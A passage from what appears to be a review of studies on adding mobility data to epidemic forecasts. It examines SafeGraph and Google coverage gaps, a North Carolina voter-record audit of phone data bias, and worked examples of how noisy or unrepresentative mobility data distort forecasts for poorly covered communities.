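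Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*, found no significant benefit overall from mobility data or from such links. They forecast cases in 28 European countries, 48 US states and Washington, DC, using a transformer, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each past day. For forecasts up to 12 days ahead between July and November 2022, they compared the network with and without Google's workplace index. The improvement was statistically significant only for the RMSE in Europe. Adding deaths and hospital admissions helped much more. The researchers infer that these figures contain information about mobility, but the figures may simply be another measure of how many people are infected.

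In a separate test without mobility data, they added links between places and forecast 3 to 36 days ahead. On average, distance-based links reduced the mean absolute error by 0.04% and learned links by 0.22%, while using both increased it by 3.2%. None of these changes was significant.

Neither test used trip flows, so the study does not show that flows are useless. The tests also covered settings where imported cases should matter least. Whole countries and states rarely have so few cases that visitors change the total much, and by mid-2022 the virus had long been everywhere.

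Two of the same researchers later reported gains from mobility data. *MiCA* (Guo, Deng and Shen, 2026) describes a small component that can be added to an existing forecasting model. It links one state to another when changes in the first state's mobility tend to come before changes in the second's. It then adds information from the linked states, with a weight that starts small and grows only if this helps in training. The links come only from the training period, so the forecasts have no access to later movement. However, the links are not measured trips, so the method could link two states that reopened a week apart even if nobody travelled between them.

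The reported average gain is 7.5% at horizons of 7 to 28 steps, which are days for COVID-19 and weeks for the other two diseases. The average covers two error measures, four datasets and two forecasting models. The table shows the change in RMSE for each dataset, with negative figures indicating improvement.

| Dataset | Simplified transformer | Simple linear model |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, US states | −0.7% | +0.9% |
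| COVID-19 deaths, US states | −3.7% | −17.4% |
| Influenza, US states | −4.2% | −15.2% |
| Dengue, Brazilian municipalities | −0.2% | −4.6% |

For COVID-19 cases, the mean absolute error fell by 0.2% for the transformer and 2.8% for the linear model, changes no larger than the variation between training runs. For these cases, the results in the 2026 paper are consistent with those in the 2025 paper, despite the papers' opposite headline claims. On the other three datasets, the weaker linear model improved more than the transformer, as expected if the extra component partly makes up for a poor baseline.

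Guo, Deng and Shen also tested three established graph networks on the COVID-19 case data. All three had a higher RMSE (1.15 to 1.23) than a plain autoregressive model (1.07). The simplified transformer had an RMSE of 0.94 without any links between states.

Duarte, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging graph neural networks and mobility data for COVID-19 forecasting*, report a much larger gain, about 80%, for 5,385 Brazilian cities. Their baseline is their own earlier graph network, not a model without mobility data, and the forecasts in this comparison look only one day ahead. For one of their two networks, the RMSE fell in three steps:

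- from 3,535 to 2,268 when they added four months of data, which also changed the test period
- to 1,150 when they used overlapping training periods, which gave the network more examples
- to 682 when they removed the weaker links between cities

Only the last step concerns mobility. It removed more than two thirds of the links and reduced the error by 41%. For the other network, the error fell by 57%. This suggests that most of the links had been making the forecasts worse. The study does not include the obvious next test, a version with no links. The researchers also forecast up to 14 days ahead in Brazil and in 205 Chinese cities, again without a case-only baseline.

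Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge-enhanced Spatio-temporal Epidemic Forecasting*, combine a graph network with an epidemic model. The network estimates infection and recovery rates for Japan's 47 prefectures, and the epidemic model uses those rates and mobility data to forecast cases up to 14 days ahead. Its overall RMSE was 10.3% lower than the next-best model's, which was a similar combined model that also uses mobility data. The test covered about two months in the summer of 2021, when the Delta variant was spreading.

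The paper reports no test of its model without mobility data, but it includes results for two simpler epidemic models that come close to such a comparison. At 14 days, a model that connects the prefectures had an RMSE of 795, against 932 for one that treats each prefecture separately. That is 15% lower, but still far above the 268 of DUET, a general time-series model. The new model had an RMSE of 230, but it differs from DUET in many ways, so the gap does not show how much the mobility data contributed.

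Duarte and colleagues report a more favourable result from Germany, where Witzke and colleagues found in 2023 that graph networks with mobility data improved forecasts of the trend during the Omicron wave, especially early signs of a reversal. A network could help spot turning points even if it hardly changes the average error, because most weeks are not turning points.

### Tickets, vehicles and passengers

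Transport records can provide trip flows without phone data. *Changes on local travel behaviors under travel reduction-related interventions during COVID-19 pandemic* describes nearly four billion smart-card records from Hong Kong's metro between January 2019 and January 2021. Each record lists the entry and exit stations, the times to the second, and whether the card was for a child, student, adult or person over 65. Adding up these records would give daily flows between stations for each age group. The study is about how people changed their travel, not about forecasting cases.

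People in Hong Kong use Octopus cards to pay for public transport and in shops. In *Real-time tracking and prediction of COVID-19 infection using digital proxies*, Leung and colleagues (2021) used data from these cards to estimate changes in how much people mixed. They put the estimates into an epidemic model and report accurate short-term forecasts, even when mixing varied widely from week to week. Mobility data should help most in such periods, but only a comparison with forecasts from the same model with mixing held constant would show how much the card data added. These short-term forecasts are also better evidence for the next week or two than for a month ahead.

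The Swiss model uses rail and road travel to forecast cases 5 to 21 days ahead. It identifies train and motorway journeys from phone records, using the masts along the route, rather than from tickets or traffic counts. Schwabe and colleagues did not report the forecast error with each kind of travel removed, so their results don't show whether train journeys predicted cases better than car journeys.

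The Brazilian network is closer to actual transport records. Its links are the number of vehicles, including boats and informal transport, that travel from one city to another in a typical week. Duarte and colleagues tested forecasts with it up to two weeks ahead. Because the figures describe a typical week, they can show which cities are connected but not how travel changed during the pandemic.

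Duarte and colleagues also cite a Madrid model by Muñoz-Organero and colleagues (2023) that used records from the city's bike-sharing scheme. It was 11.7% more accurate than baseline models without mobility data, though they don't say how far ahead it forecast. Few people can have caught the virus while cycling, so the number of rides was probably a proxy for how much people were going out in general.

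The formula for other imported infections also applies to air passengers. If 20,000 people a week arrive from a country where 0.5% of residents are infected, about 100 of them will be infected. Those arrivals would triple the number of infections in a city that has 50, but add only 1% in a city that has 10,000. Passenger counts should therefore improve forecasts most when a virus or a new variant first arrives, provided the country of departure tests enough people to estimate how many are infected.

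In the Dutch forecasts, leaving out foreign travel may have mattered even later. Errors were generally higher in municipalities on the Belgian and German borders than in their neighbours further inland. Haarlemmermeer, which contains Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, had the 12th-highest average error of the 355 municipalities. Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues think infections from abroad are the likely reason, but they did not run the model with foreign trips included.

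## Who is missing from mobility data

These forecasts all use some people's recorded movements to represent everyone's. The records can be misleading if they cover too few people or an unrepresentative mix of people, or if they measure the wrong kind of movement.

### Coverage, representativeness and validity

Coverage is the share of a population whose movement appears in a dataset. In two years of SafeGraph data, the average US county had about 5,400 phones a day, but the county with the fewest had about eight, according to *Change of human mobility during COVID-19* (2021). If half of a county's residents stayed at home one day, an estimate of that share from eight randomly chosen phones would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for 5,400 phones. A mobility index based on eight phones will therefore vary widely from day to day even if people's behaviour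 stays the same.

Representativeness is how closely the people in a dataset match the population in composition and behaviour. Suppose a quarter of a county's residents are over 65, but they own only 10% of the recorded phones. Everyone initially makes the same number of trips. Older residents then cut their trips by 60%, and everyone else cuts theirs by 20%. Total trips fall by 30%, but the phone data show a fall of only 24%. Recording ten times as many phones with the same mix of owners would still give 24%.

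Mobility data are valid if they measure the movement that matters for infection. For example, *It's complicated* (Jewell, Futoma and colleagues, 2021) points out that none of Google's six categories specifically captures trips to schools or universities. Even if Google recorded every resident's phone, its figures might barely change when schools reopened.

Jewell and colleagues also compared Google's categories with SafeGraph's figures for the share of phones that stayed at home all day. The two were closely correlated from March to June 2020, when nearly all kinds of movement changed together. The correlations then weakened as people resumed some activities sooner than others. From then on, a forecaster's choice of measure mattered more, and it was harder to know which one best reflected risky contact.

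### How a person drops out of the data

Only people who own a smartphone can appear in SafeGraph's data. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Guha and colleagues, 2021) cites survey figures showing that 81% of Americans owned one in 2019, including 96% of those aged 18 to 29 but only 53% of those over 65. Ownership hardly differed by race, at 82% among white, 80% among Latino and 79% among African-American people. Differences in ownership could therefore explain a large age gap in the data, but not a large racial gap.

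To be counted, a person must also use an app that supplies SafeGraph with location data. These apps include navigation, weather and social media apps, but SafeGraph doesn't disclose which ones. Their users could differ greatly from the population. Snapchat, for example, reached 69% of American teenagers but 24% of adults, according to a report that Coston and colleagues cite. Some older people use a smartphone mainly for calls, so they may not use any of the apps that supply the data.

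A person must also let the app use their location, which for Google's data means turning on Location History. The share of people who do so, and their demographics, can vary between places, according to *Impacts of social distancing policies on mobility and COVID-19 case growth*. The same percentage change in mobility in two counties may therefore describe different kinds of people.

Even with her consent, the data may include only part of her day. *Spatial and Temporal Characterization of Activity in Public Space, 2019–2020* reports that some phones appear only while a particular app is in use, and that phones enter and leave the sample as their owners install apps or change settings. If she checks the weather at breakfast and then closes the app, SafeGraph may record her at home but miss her trip to the supermarket. Because phones record locations unevenly over time, *Correcting temporal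 bias in mobility data using time-use surveys* (2026) checks results from phone data against a national survey of how Americans spend their time.

SafeGraph tries to assign each phone a home area from its night-time locations. *Analysis of mobility data to build contact networks for COVID-19* notes that this isn't possible for every phone. The method can also place night workers in the wrong area. Coston and colleagues expect many such errors, because some census block groups had four times as many recorded phones as residents.

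Finally, privacy rules can remove the link between her trips and her home area. If fewer than five phones from a block group visit a place in a month, SafeGraph leaves out where those visitors came from, according to *College openings in the United States increase mobility and COVID-19 incidence*. She might be one of 30 people from her block group who visit the same church in a city, but one of only three in a small town, where the data would not show which area she came from.

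Small differences at each step multiply. In this example, only the ownership rates are real:

| Share of people who | Aged 18–29 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Own a smartphone | 96% | 53% |
| Use a contributing app, if they own one | 50% | 40% |
| Allow location access, if they use the app | 30% | 25% |
| Get a home area, if they allow access | 80% | 80% |
| Appear in the data with a home area | 11.5% | 4.2% |

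Younger adults are 1.8 times as likely to own a smartphone, but 2.7 times as likely to appear in the data.

### Checking phones against voters in North Carolina

SafeGraph does not know the age or race of the people whose phones it records. To check its sample for bias, it assumed that the phones in each block group had the same demographic mix as the residents, added up the block groups nationally, and concluded that its data were well sampled. This assumption could hide bias within a block group, where Black people may be half of the residents but own far fewer than half of the recorded phones.

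Coston and colleagues avoided this assumption by studying the November 2018 general election, for which official records show who went where. North Carolina's records list who voted in person on election day, along with their age, precinct and usually their race. The researchers bought the records from L2, a company that compiles voter files and estimates race where it is missing. They used a state list of polling places to find where each precinct voted, then matched 539,607 of about 1.58 million voters to 558 polling places in SafeGraph's data. The matched voters closely resembled the full group in age and race, with 25% over 65 (compared with 26% of all voters) and 70% white (compared with 71%).

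Polling places such as churches and community centres also have visitors who are not there to vote. To remove them, the researchers subtracted the average number of phones on the days before and after:

coverage = (phones on election day − average of adjacent days) / number of voters

Suppose the data show 50 phones at a polling place on election day, 28 the day before and 32 the day after. Subtracting the average of the other two days, 30, leaves 20 phones attributed to voters. If 1,500 people voted there, the data cover 1.3% of them. The researchers excluded schools because their ordinary traffic was too irregular for this method.

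The total number of phones rose sharply on election day, so the data reflected the event, but phone counts at individual polling places matched turnout poorly. The rank correlation between extra phones and voters was 0.38, and places with 20 extra phones had from about 300 to 2,300 voters.

Coverage tended to be lower where more voters were over 65 (rank correlation −0.14) and where more were non-white (−0.11), though both correlations are weak. Coverage was about 3% at polling places in both the youngest and the whitest quarter, but 0.7% at those in both the oldest and the least white quarter. Stanford HAI's *Finding the COVID-19 Victims that Big Data Misses* (2021), a summary from the university's AI institute, highlights this more than fourfold gap. The 558 polling places were divided into 16 groups by age and race, averaging only about 35 places each.

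Polling places with older voters might also differ in some permanent way. They might more often be fire stations, for example, which have few other visitors. To check this, Coston and colleagues repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays, as if the same voters had come each day. A permanent difference would produce similar correlations on those days, but for both age and race, the correlation was most negative on election day.

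They then analysed age and race together, because places with younger voters also tended to have more non-white voters, which can partly hide both gaps. The association with age was again stronger on election day than on any of the 40 ordinary days. The association with race was at least as strong on one of those ordinary days as on election day.

This test can't rule out differences that exist only on election day. If polling places with younger voters stayed open to other visitors while those with older voters closed to them, the extra visitors would make coverage of younger voters look better than it was. The result also might not apply to ordinary days if, for instance, older people left their phones at home only when they voted. Coston and colleagues consider both problems unlikely.

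They also examined what would happen if a health department used phone counts to choose busy places for COVID-19 testing. Among places with the same rank by phone count, the true rank was nearly five places higher for each additional percentage point of voters over 65, and 0.7 places higher for each additional point of non-white voters. A place where the share of voters over 65 was ten points higher would therefore belong about 47 places higher in a list of 558.

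The researchers then asked how a department would divide supplies such as masks if it followed phone counts instead of voter numbers. They split the polling places at the median age share and the median non-white share:

| Polling places with | Share by phones | Share by voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, whiter voters | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, less white voters | 33% | 35% | −5% |
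| Older, whiter voters | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, less white voters | 13% | 21% | −37% |

The last column uses unrounded shares. Most of the shortfall is at places with older, less white voters. The differences for the two middle groups are small enough to be due to chance.

The audit covers one state on one day, 16 months before pandemic restrictions began, and the mix of apps may have changed by then. It includes only people who voted in person. Voters are older and whiter than the general population, and the researchers suggest that the gaps could be larger in the whole population. The results also describe places, not individuals. If older voters more often live in rural areas with poor phone reception, for example, the phone data would under-count areas with many older residents because reception there is poor for people of all ages, not because older people use their phones less.

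### How SafeGraph's sample changes with place and time

Li, Ning and colleagues (2024) examined SafeGraph's sample across the United States from 2018 to 2022 in *Understanding the bias of mobile location data across spatial scales*. For each area, they divided the number of phones whose home was there by the area's population. This sampling rate averaged 7.5% but varied between 4.5% and 14.5% from month to month.

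The national sampling rate fell from 13.4% in May 2022 to 4.9% in July, perhaps because of a disruption at a data supplier. Without an adjustment for the smaller sample, visit counts would have fallen by about 63% even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The sampling rate also fell after the pandemic began, possibly because people who went out less used location-based apps less. A fall in recorded visits in spring 2020 could reflect both fewer trips and fewer recorded phones.

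SafeGraph's sample looks best at county level, where the correlation between the number of phones and the number of residents in 2019 was 0.99 for urban counties and 0.93 for rural ones. But such correlations can be high even when coverage is uneven. If three counties have 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million residents and sampling rates of 10%, 5% and 7.5%, the correlation is above 0.99, although the smallest county's sampling rate is twice that of the middle one.

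The match was worse for census tracts, which contain about three block groups on average. In 2019, the correlation was 0.83 for rural tracts and 0.68 for urban ones. The urban correlation fell from about 0.81 in 2018 to 0.61 in 2022. SafeGraph reported a correlation of only 0.18 for block groups in October 2019. Privacy rules add to the error in such small areas. Li and colleagues note that SafeGraph reported any count from two to four phones as four.

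The direction of the bias can depend on the geographic scale. In 2019, the sample under-represented rural residents at county level but over-represented them at tract and block-group level, partly because the definitions of "rural" differ. Sampling rates tended to be higher in the South and lower in the Northeast and West.

To estimate bias by age, race and income, Li and colleagues used the same kind of assumption as SafeGraph, giving each block group's phones the demographic mix of its residents:

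bias = group's estimated share of phones / group's share of population − 1

Suppose two block groups have 1,000 residents each. The first is 80% Hispanic and has 50 phones, while the second is 20% Hispanic and has 100. The method attributes 40 + 20 = 60 of the 150 phones, or 40%, to Hispanic residents, who make up 50% of the population. The resulting bias estimate is −20%, and it would be the same if every phone belonged to a non-Hispanic resident.

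The table gives the median bias across states:

| Group | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black residents | +8.8% | −4.6% | −7.1% |
| Hispanic residents | +2.5% | −5.8% | −2.2% |
| Residents over 65 | −1.0% | +1.9% | +2.4% |
| Households with income under $20,000 | +2.3% | −3.6% | +1.4% |
| Households with income over $100,000 | −0.6% | +2.9% | −1.7% |

Black, Hispanic and low-income groups went from over-represented in 2018 to under-represented in 2020, so a correction based on the 2018 sample would have made the 2020 data worse for them. Most of the median biases are small, but some local errors are large. In rural counties in 2020, the bias for Black residents ranged from −97% to +210%. Such extreme values can arise where a group has very few members.

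Li and colleagues found that people over 65 were not generally under-represented from 2020 to 2022, which seems to contradict the North Carolina audit. They suggest that older Americans may have caught up in phone use. But their method can only detect whether areas with many older residents have enough phones, not whether older people own them, and in 2019 only 53% of people over 65 had a smartphone. The audit is better evidence of an age gap because its voter records include actual ages, though it covers far fewer places and only one day.

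Li and colleagues note that SafeGraph does not track the phones of people under 16, so its data omit children and include a school run only through an adult's phone.

### Counties and towns with no data

Some places are missing entirely. Abrar and colleagues had complete Google workplace figures for only 990 counties, 32% of the US total. Studies that accept some missing days can include more. *Identifying the Socioeconomic, Demographic, and Political Determinants of Social Mobility* uses Google data for 1,089 counties, and *Effectiveness of COVID-19 shelter-in-place orders varied by state* includes 1,184 for February to April 2020. Google has less data for sparsely populated counties, so the 1,089-county sample includes relatively few in the Midwest and Southwest. *The forecast of COVID-19 spread risk at the county level* uses Apple data downloaded in February 2021, which had no figures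 for 1,075 counties because too few people there had requested directions.

Other counties have figures on some days but not others. In New York State, these gaps were more common in small counties, according to *Dynamic coupling between the COVID-19 epidemic timeline and the behavioral response*. They affected data on visits to parks most, and data on shops and workplaces least. *Bayesian space-time SIR modeling of Covid-19 in two US states* uses only Google's workplace and residential figures, because the others had missing values or did not reflect common behaviour in both states.

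A fall in movement can itself create a gap in the data. Suppose Google normally counts 130 users a day at a county's transit stations. If visits fall by 40%, the count drops to 78, below Google's threshold of 100, so the figure disappears just when movement has changed sharply. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bayesian spatio-temporal modeling for policy evaluation* that missing values in policy data are often related to the outcome under study, which can bias the results.

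Researchers can estimate the missing values. Jewell and colleagues estimated them in Google's data from each county's other mobility figures and trends in its wider area, which let them include 2,951 counties. But if a rural county behaves differently from the places around it, the estimates may not reflect the difference.

County figures can also hide missing towns. *Change of human mobility during COVID-19* found SafeGraph phones in all 3,100 counties it studied. But *Networked risk perception and behavioral bubbles* (Ilami, Comola and colleagues, 2026) covered only 313 of the 351 municipalities in Massachusetts, because the other 38, mostly small towns in the west and centre of the state, were absent from SafeGraph's place-level data. A forecaster using these data would have no trip flows to show how infections might reach those towns.

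### Other countries and transport records

Audits as detailed as the one in North Carolina seem to be rare outside the United States. Coston and colleagues cite earlier research that raised concerns about phone data, including low coverage of older people. That research includes a 2012 study of phone ownership in Kenya by Wesolowski and colleagues.

A mobile operator's records don't depend on apps, but they cover only its own customers. The Israeli forecasts used data from more than three million customers in a country of about nine million people. If one operator attracts more young people or city dwellers than its rivals, its records will be unrepresentative even if they cover a third of the population.

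Records from one form of transport miss everyone who travels by other means. If 300 of 500 metro commuters switched to driving because they feared infection, ticket gates would record a 60% fall in trips, although just as many people would be travelling to work. Taxi records in New York City capture trips in Lower Manhattan well but miss many in the suburbs, where fewer people take taxis.

Google's and Apple's phone data on public transport can differ greatly from transit agencies' own data, according to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Transit Supply During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), a study of 232 US agencies. The study therefore used Google's figures for grocery shops and parks instead.

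Hong Kong's metro cards indicate the passenger's age group, so researchers could compare the age mix of passengers with that of the city's population. SafeGraph's data include no ages, so they don't allow this comparison.

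## How gaps in coverage turn into forecast errors

Low coverage does not by itself bias a forecast. Suppose a company records 5% of a county's residents, and these people make 2,000 trips on a normal day and 1,200 during a lockdown. The mobility index is 60% of normal. With coverage of 50%, both counts would be ten times higher and the index would still be 60%:

index = (coverage × trips now) / (coverage × trips before) = trips now / trips before

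Google's figures compare each county with its own earlier level, which, as Jewell and colleagues note, removes differences in population. Even raw mobility counts need not cause errors if each county has its own model, because halving all the counts doubles the coefficient that the model estimates and leaves the forecast unchanged.

Trip flows are more sensitive, because a model that misses half the trips into a town also misses half the infected visitors. An error that is the same everywhere still does limited damage. *Time-aggregated mobile phone mobility data are sufficient for modelling influenza spread* discusses this for Bangladesh, where 54% of people had a mobile subscription in 2017 and subscribers probably travelled more than others. Phone data would then exaggerate travel, but if they exaggerated it equally everywhere, an epidemic model should still correctly predict when the disease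 reaches each place relative to the others.

The undercount no longer cancels out when the sample is so small that chance matters, when it under-records people who behave differently from the rest of the population, or when coverage changes over time. Even with accurate data, a forecaster can go wrong by assuming that movement has the same effect on cases everywhere.

### Noise in small samples

Suppose the mobility index is the share of residents who leave home on a given day. If the true share is p and the data cover n randomly chosen phones, the standard error is:

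standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 5% coverage, a county of 2,000 people has 100 recorded phones. If 60% of residents leave home, the index has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, so it will often read 55% or 65%. In a county of 200,000, with 10,000 recorded phones, the standard error is 0.5 points.

This calculation assumes that every phone counts equally. In *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (2025), den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara found that a fifth of the users in one phone dataset produced about 60% of the location records in New York City in April 2019. If an index weighted users by their number of records, 100 phones with records this unevenly distributed would be about as informative as 50 equally weighted phones, and the small county's standard error would rise to 6.9 points.

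Noise makes a model underestimate the effect of movement. Much of the rise and fall in a noisy index has nothing to do with real movement, so cases don't respond to it, and the fitted coefficient is too small. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, give the formula for a model with one predictor:

estimated coefficient = true coefficient × V / (V + E)

Noise in the mobility data shrinks the model's estimated coefficient to V/(V + E) of its true value, where V is the variance of true movement and E is the variance of the noise. In the small county, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so E is 24. If the true share of people leaving home has a standard deviation of 5 points from week to week, V is 25 and the estimated coefficient is only 51% of its true value. In the large county, it is 99%. Noise matters less when movement changes sharply,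 as in spring 2020. If the standard deviation of true movement is 15 points, the estimate is 90% of the true value even in the small county.

A smaller coefficient is the right response to noisy data, as long as the data are as noisy when the model is used as when it was fitted. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) showed this with simulated medical prediction models. Equal noise made the predictions less accurate but not systematically too extreme. When a predictor was noisier in use than in fitting, the predictions became too extreme, which lowers the calibration slope from its ideal value of 1. The median slope fell to 0.38 when the noise was purely random.

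The same thing happens when a forecaster applies a coefficient from large counties to a small county. The table shows this for the county of 2,000 people. Each figure is the squared forecast error due to changes in movement, as a percentage of that error without mobility data.

| Standard deviation of true movement | With the county's own coefficient | With the large counties' coefficient |
|---|---|---|
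| 15 points | 10% | 11% |
| 5 points | 49% | 96% |
| 3 points | 73% | 267% |

The middle column is E / (V + E) and the last is approximately E / V. The small county's forecasts always improve at least a little with its own coefficient, if it has enough data to estimate that coefficient well. They get worse with the large counties' coefficient whenever the noise varies more than the movement does.

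Correlations between mobility and case growth fit this account but don't prove it. Li, Rudolph and Mennis (2020), in *Association Between Population Mobility Reductions and New COVID-19 Diagnoses*, compared Google's mobility figures with the growth in cases 11 days later, between February and April 2020. Most large central metropolitan counties had significant correlations for every type of place except parks, but the most rural counties usually had none. The difference could also arise because rural counties had few cases at that stage, which makes growth rates noisy too, or because cutting trips has less effect where people live far apart.

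### Groups that change their movement by different amounts

An unrepresentative sample causes a different kind of error, whose size depends on who lives in the area. Suppose groups A and B made the same number of trips per person before the pandemic, and then A cut its trips by 50% and B by 10%. If B makes up 30% of residents, the true cut is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38%. If the data include people in B at half the rate of people in A, B's weight falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the recorded cut is (0.7 × 50 + 0.15 × 10) / 0.85 = 42.9%.

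| Group B's share of residents | True cut | Recorded cut | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 38% | 42.9% | 4.9 |
| 50% | 30% | 36.7% | 6.7 |
| 70% | 22% | 28.5% | 6.5 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The error peaks in mixed areas, at 6.9 points when B makes up 59% of residents. Where everyone belongs to B, the data have half the usual coverage but no error of this kind, because the missing people behave like the recorded ones. In general:

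error = (A's cut − B's cut) × (A's share of the recorded people − A's share of residents)

The error is therefore zero if the groups behave alike or if the data record them equally. *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates using multilevel regression* (2026) likewise warns that the bias can be substantial when unequally recorded groups also move differently. As B's share of residents rises, the error first grows and then disappears, so an analyst who looks for a steady rise in forecast errors could miss it.

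The gap in recording varies from city to city. For ten US cities, Den Nijs and colleagues estimated how the amount of data from a typical resident depends on the neighbourhood's make-up. Poverty lowered the amount by up to 14.5% in Phoenix but only 4.9% in San Jose. In New York, neighbourhoods with many graduates produced up to 7% less data than the typical neighbourhood, but in San Antonio they produced up to 24.6% more.

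The effect of a wrong index on a forecast depends on how the forecaster uses the index. Suppose that in the area where B makes up 70% of residents, each infection caused 1.3 others before the cut in movement, and that transmission falls in proportion to movement. With the true cut of 22%, each infection now causes 1.01 others, and after four generations, or 20 days, new infections are 6% above their starting level. A model that uses the recorded cut of 28.5% without correcting it would estimate 0.93 others per infection and forecast a 25% fall over the same period.

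Fitting a model to this area alone could correct the exaggeration. If the recorded cut is always 1.3 times the true one, the fitted coefficient will be smaller by the same factor, and the two errors will cancel. But this works only while the two groups' cuts stay in the same proportion. Suppose A's cut later eases from 50% to 30%, while B's deepens from 10% to 20%. The true cut grows slightly, from 22% to 23%, but the recorded cut shrinks from 28.5% to 24.6%. Because the index falsely shows people going out more, even a model fitted to this area could wrongly forecast a rise in cases.

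### One coefficient for every area

Many forecasters fit one model to all areas. McDonald and colleagues did this when they tested their health and search signals, so each fit used 6,426 observations. Fitting a separate model for each hospital region would have meant estimating seven coefficients from only 21 overlapping weekly averages.

A mobility coefficient shared across counties mostly reflects the areas that supply most of the data. Fewer trips mean fewer contacts at work in a county of office workers. Where many people work in warehouses or food plants, residents may give up restaurants and shopping but still have contacts at work, so the same fall in movement prevents fewer infections. Poor coverage makes the problem worse, because counties with missing figures often drop out of the fitting data.

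Suppose that a 20-point fall in movement lowers weekly case growth by 10 points in office counties but by only 4 in counties with more essential work. If nine tenths of the data come from office counties and movement varies equally in both kinds, a single model fitted to all the counties estimates an effect of 9.4 points. In a county with more essential work, that overstates the fall in growth by 5.4 points, while a baseline that uses only case data and misses the fall entirely is off by 4 points. Mobility data make the forecast worse than this baseline whenever the shared estimate is more than twice the local effect.

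Jewell and colleagues found large local differences of this kind when they related Google's index to the growth of infections over a year. The link was strong in New York in the first two of four 13-week waves, and in Green Bay, Wisconsin, in the last three. Across most of the South, the estimated effect in the first wave was close to zero. Their model explained 16% of the variation in growth rates with one coefficient for the whole country and all four waves, and 26% with a separate coefficient for each wave and each group of counties linked by commuting. The separate coefficients raised the figure from 19% to 40% in the Northeast, but only from 12% to 15% in the South.

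These figures measure how well the model fits the data, so they don't show how much local coefficients would improve forecasts. The model also became too flexible when the researchers let the effect of mobility change every month, and the estimates swung widely and seemed to reflect noise.

A shared coefficient can produce unequal errors even if movement has the same effect everywhere and the data are equally noisy everywhere. Suppose office counties cut movement by 50 points and essential-work counties by 20, and each point lowers case growth by half a point. There are equal numbers of both, and noise shrinks the shared coefficient to 80% of its true value. The model then pulls both forecasts towards the average:

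| County | True fall in growth | Forecast fall |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 25 points | 23.5 points |
| Essential work | 10 points | 11.5 points |

A linear regression fitted to noisy mobility data forecasts too few cases in essential-work counties and too many in office counties. Khani and Liang derived this result for linear regression in general and tested it on school grades, law students' grades and local crime rates. Noise widened the gap in errors between groups in the school and crime data, but not in the law school data, where the groups had similar averages and spreads. Giving each group its own constant in the model removes the average error, but areas in different groups then get different forecasts even if their mobility figures are the same.

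### A changing set of phones

The undercount cancels out of a mobility index only if coverage stays constant. Otherwise:

index = (coverage now / coverage before) × (trips now / trips before)

When a sample of phones shrinks, as SafeGraph's did in mid-2022, the number of recorded trips falls even if people are moving as much as before. Dividing trips by the number of active phones corrects for this, but not for a change in who owns those phones. Li and colleagues found that SafeGraph's national sampling rate was lower for rural than for urban residents until late 2019 and higher afterwards.

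In the area split equally between groups A and B, the recorded cut in mobility was 36.7%. If a new app joins the dataset and raises B's recording rate to A's, the recorded cut becomes 30%, the true figure. The mobility index therefore rises by almost seven points although nobody has changed their behaviour, and a model fitted to the old sample would forecast more cases than before.

*Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys* finds that phone data also over-represent some hours of the day and under-represent others, in a pattern that differs by income group. A change in when people go out could therefore look like a change in how often they go out. Many people's daily routines changed in 2020, but the study's phone data are from 2016 and 2017, so they can't show how large this effect was during the pandemic.

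The size of the sample can also change the best coefficient. When SafeGraph's coverage fell by almost two thirds in 2022, the noise variance in a typical area would have risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level. A coefficient fitted before the fall would have been too large after it, as in Luijken and colleagues' simulations where the data were noisier when the model was used than when it was fitted. Frequent refitting limits this error. A model that uses the latest 21 days drops the old sample within three weeks, while one that uses 60 days keeps some of it for two months.

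### Missed benefit and harm

Poor coverage can leave a community without the gains that others get from mobility data, so that the data's added value is about zero, or it can make the added value negative, meaning the community's forecasts are worse than they would be without the data.

Suppose a case-only baseline has an error of 20 cases per 100,000 people in each of two counties, and adding mobility data lowers the error to 17 in the well-covered county. If the error stays at 20 in the poorly covered county, its residents miss a benefit. If it rises to 23, the mobility data have made their forecast worse. Researchers can tell which happened by comparing the mobility model with the case-only baseline in the poorly covered county. Comparing the mobility model's errors between the two counties would show only that it is less accurate in the poorly covered one, which is true in both cases.

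How a noisy mobility index affects a county's forecast depends largely on whether each county has its own model. A regularised model penalises large coefficients, so a predictor must improve the fit noticeably to get much weight. If a county has its own regularised model and its mobility index is very noisy, the index's coefficient shrinks towards zero and the forecast becomes almost the same as one based on cases alone. A model shared across counties gives the noisy index the same weight as an accurate one.

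| Source of error | Each county has its own regularised model | All counties share one model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Mostly missed benefit | Harm where noise varies more than movement |
| Unequal recording of groups | Little effect until the groups' relative behaviour changes, then possible harm | Possible harm, mainly in mixed areas |
| Different effects of movement | The coefficient can adapt | Harm where the shared coefficient is more than twice the local one |
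| Changes in the set of phones | Possible harm until the model adapts | Possible harm, even in areas where the sample has not changed |

The last entry arises because a change in some areas' data alters the coefficient for all of them.

*Systematic analysis of the effectiveness of adding human mobility data* fitted a separate regularised regression for each county, and mobility data still made its forecasts worse in some periods, which a shared coefficient can't explain. The regularisation penalty reduces the weight of a predictor that was useless in the training period, but it doesn't help if a useful relationship stops holding afterwards. Sixty days of seven-day averages also contain only about nine separate weeks, so a county's model can easily fit a coincidence.

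Under-reported cases can also cause unequal forecast errors. *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models* (2022) found that errors varied with counties' demographics. It attributes this to biased mobility data but acknowledges that under-reporting of cases may be partly responsible.

### Bias carried through epidemic models

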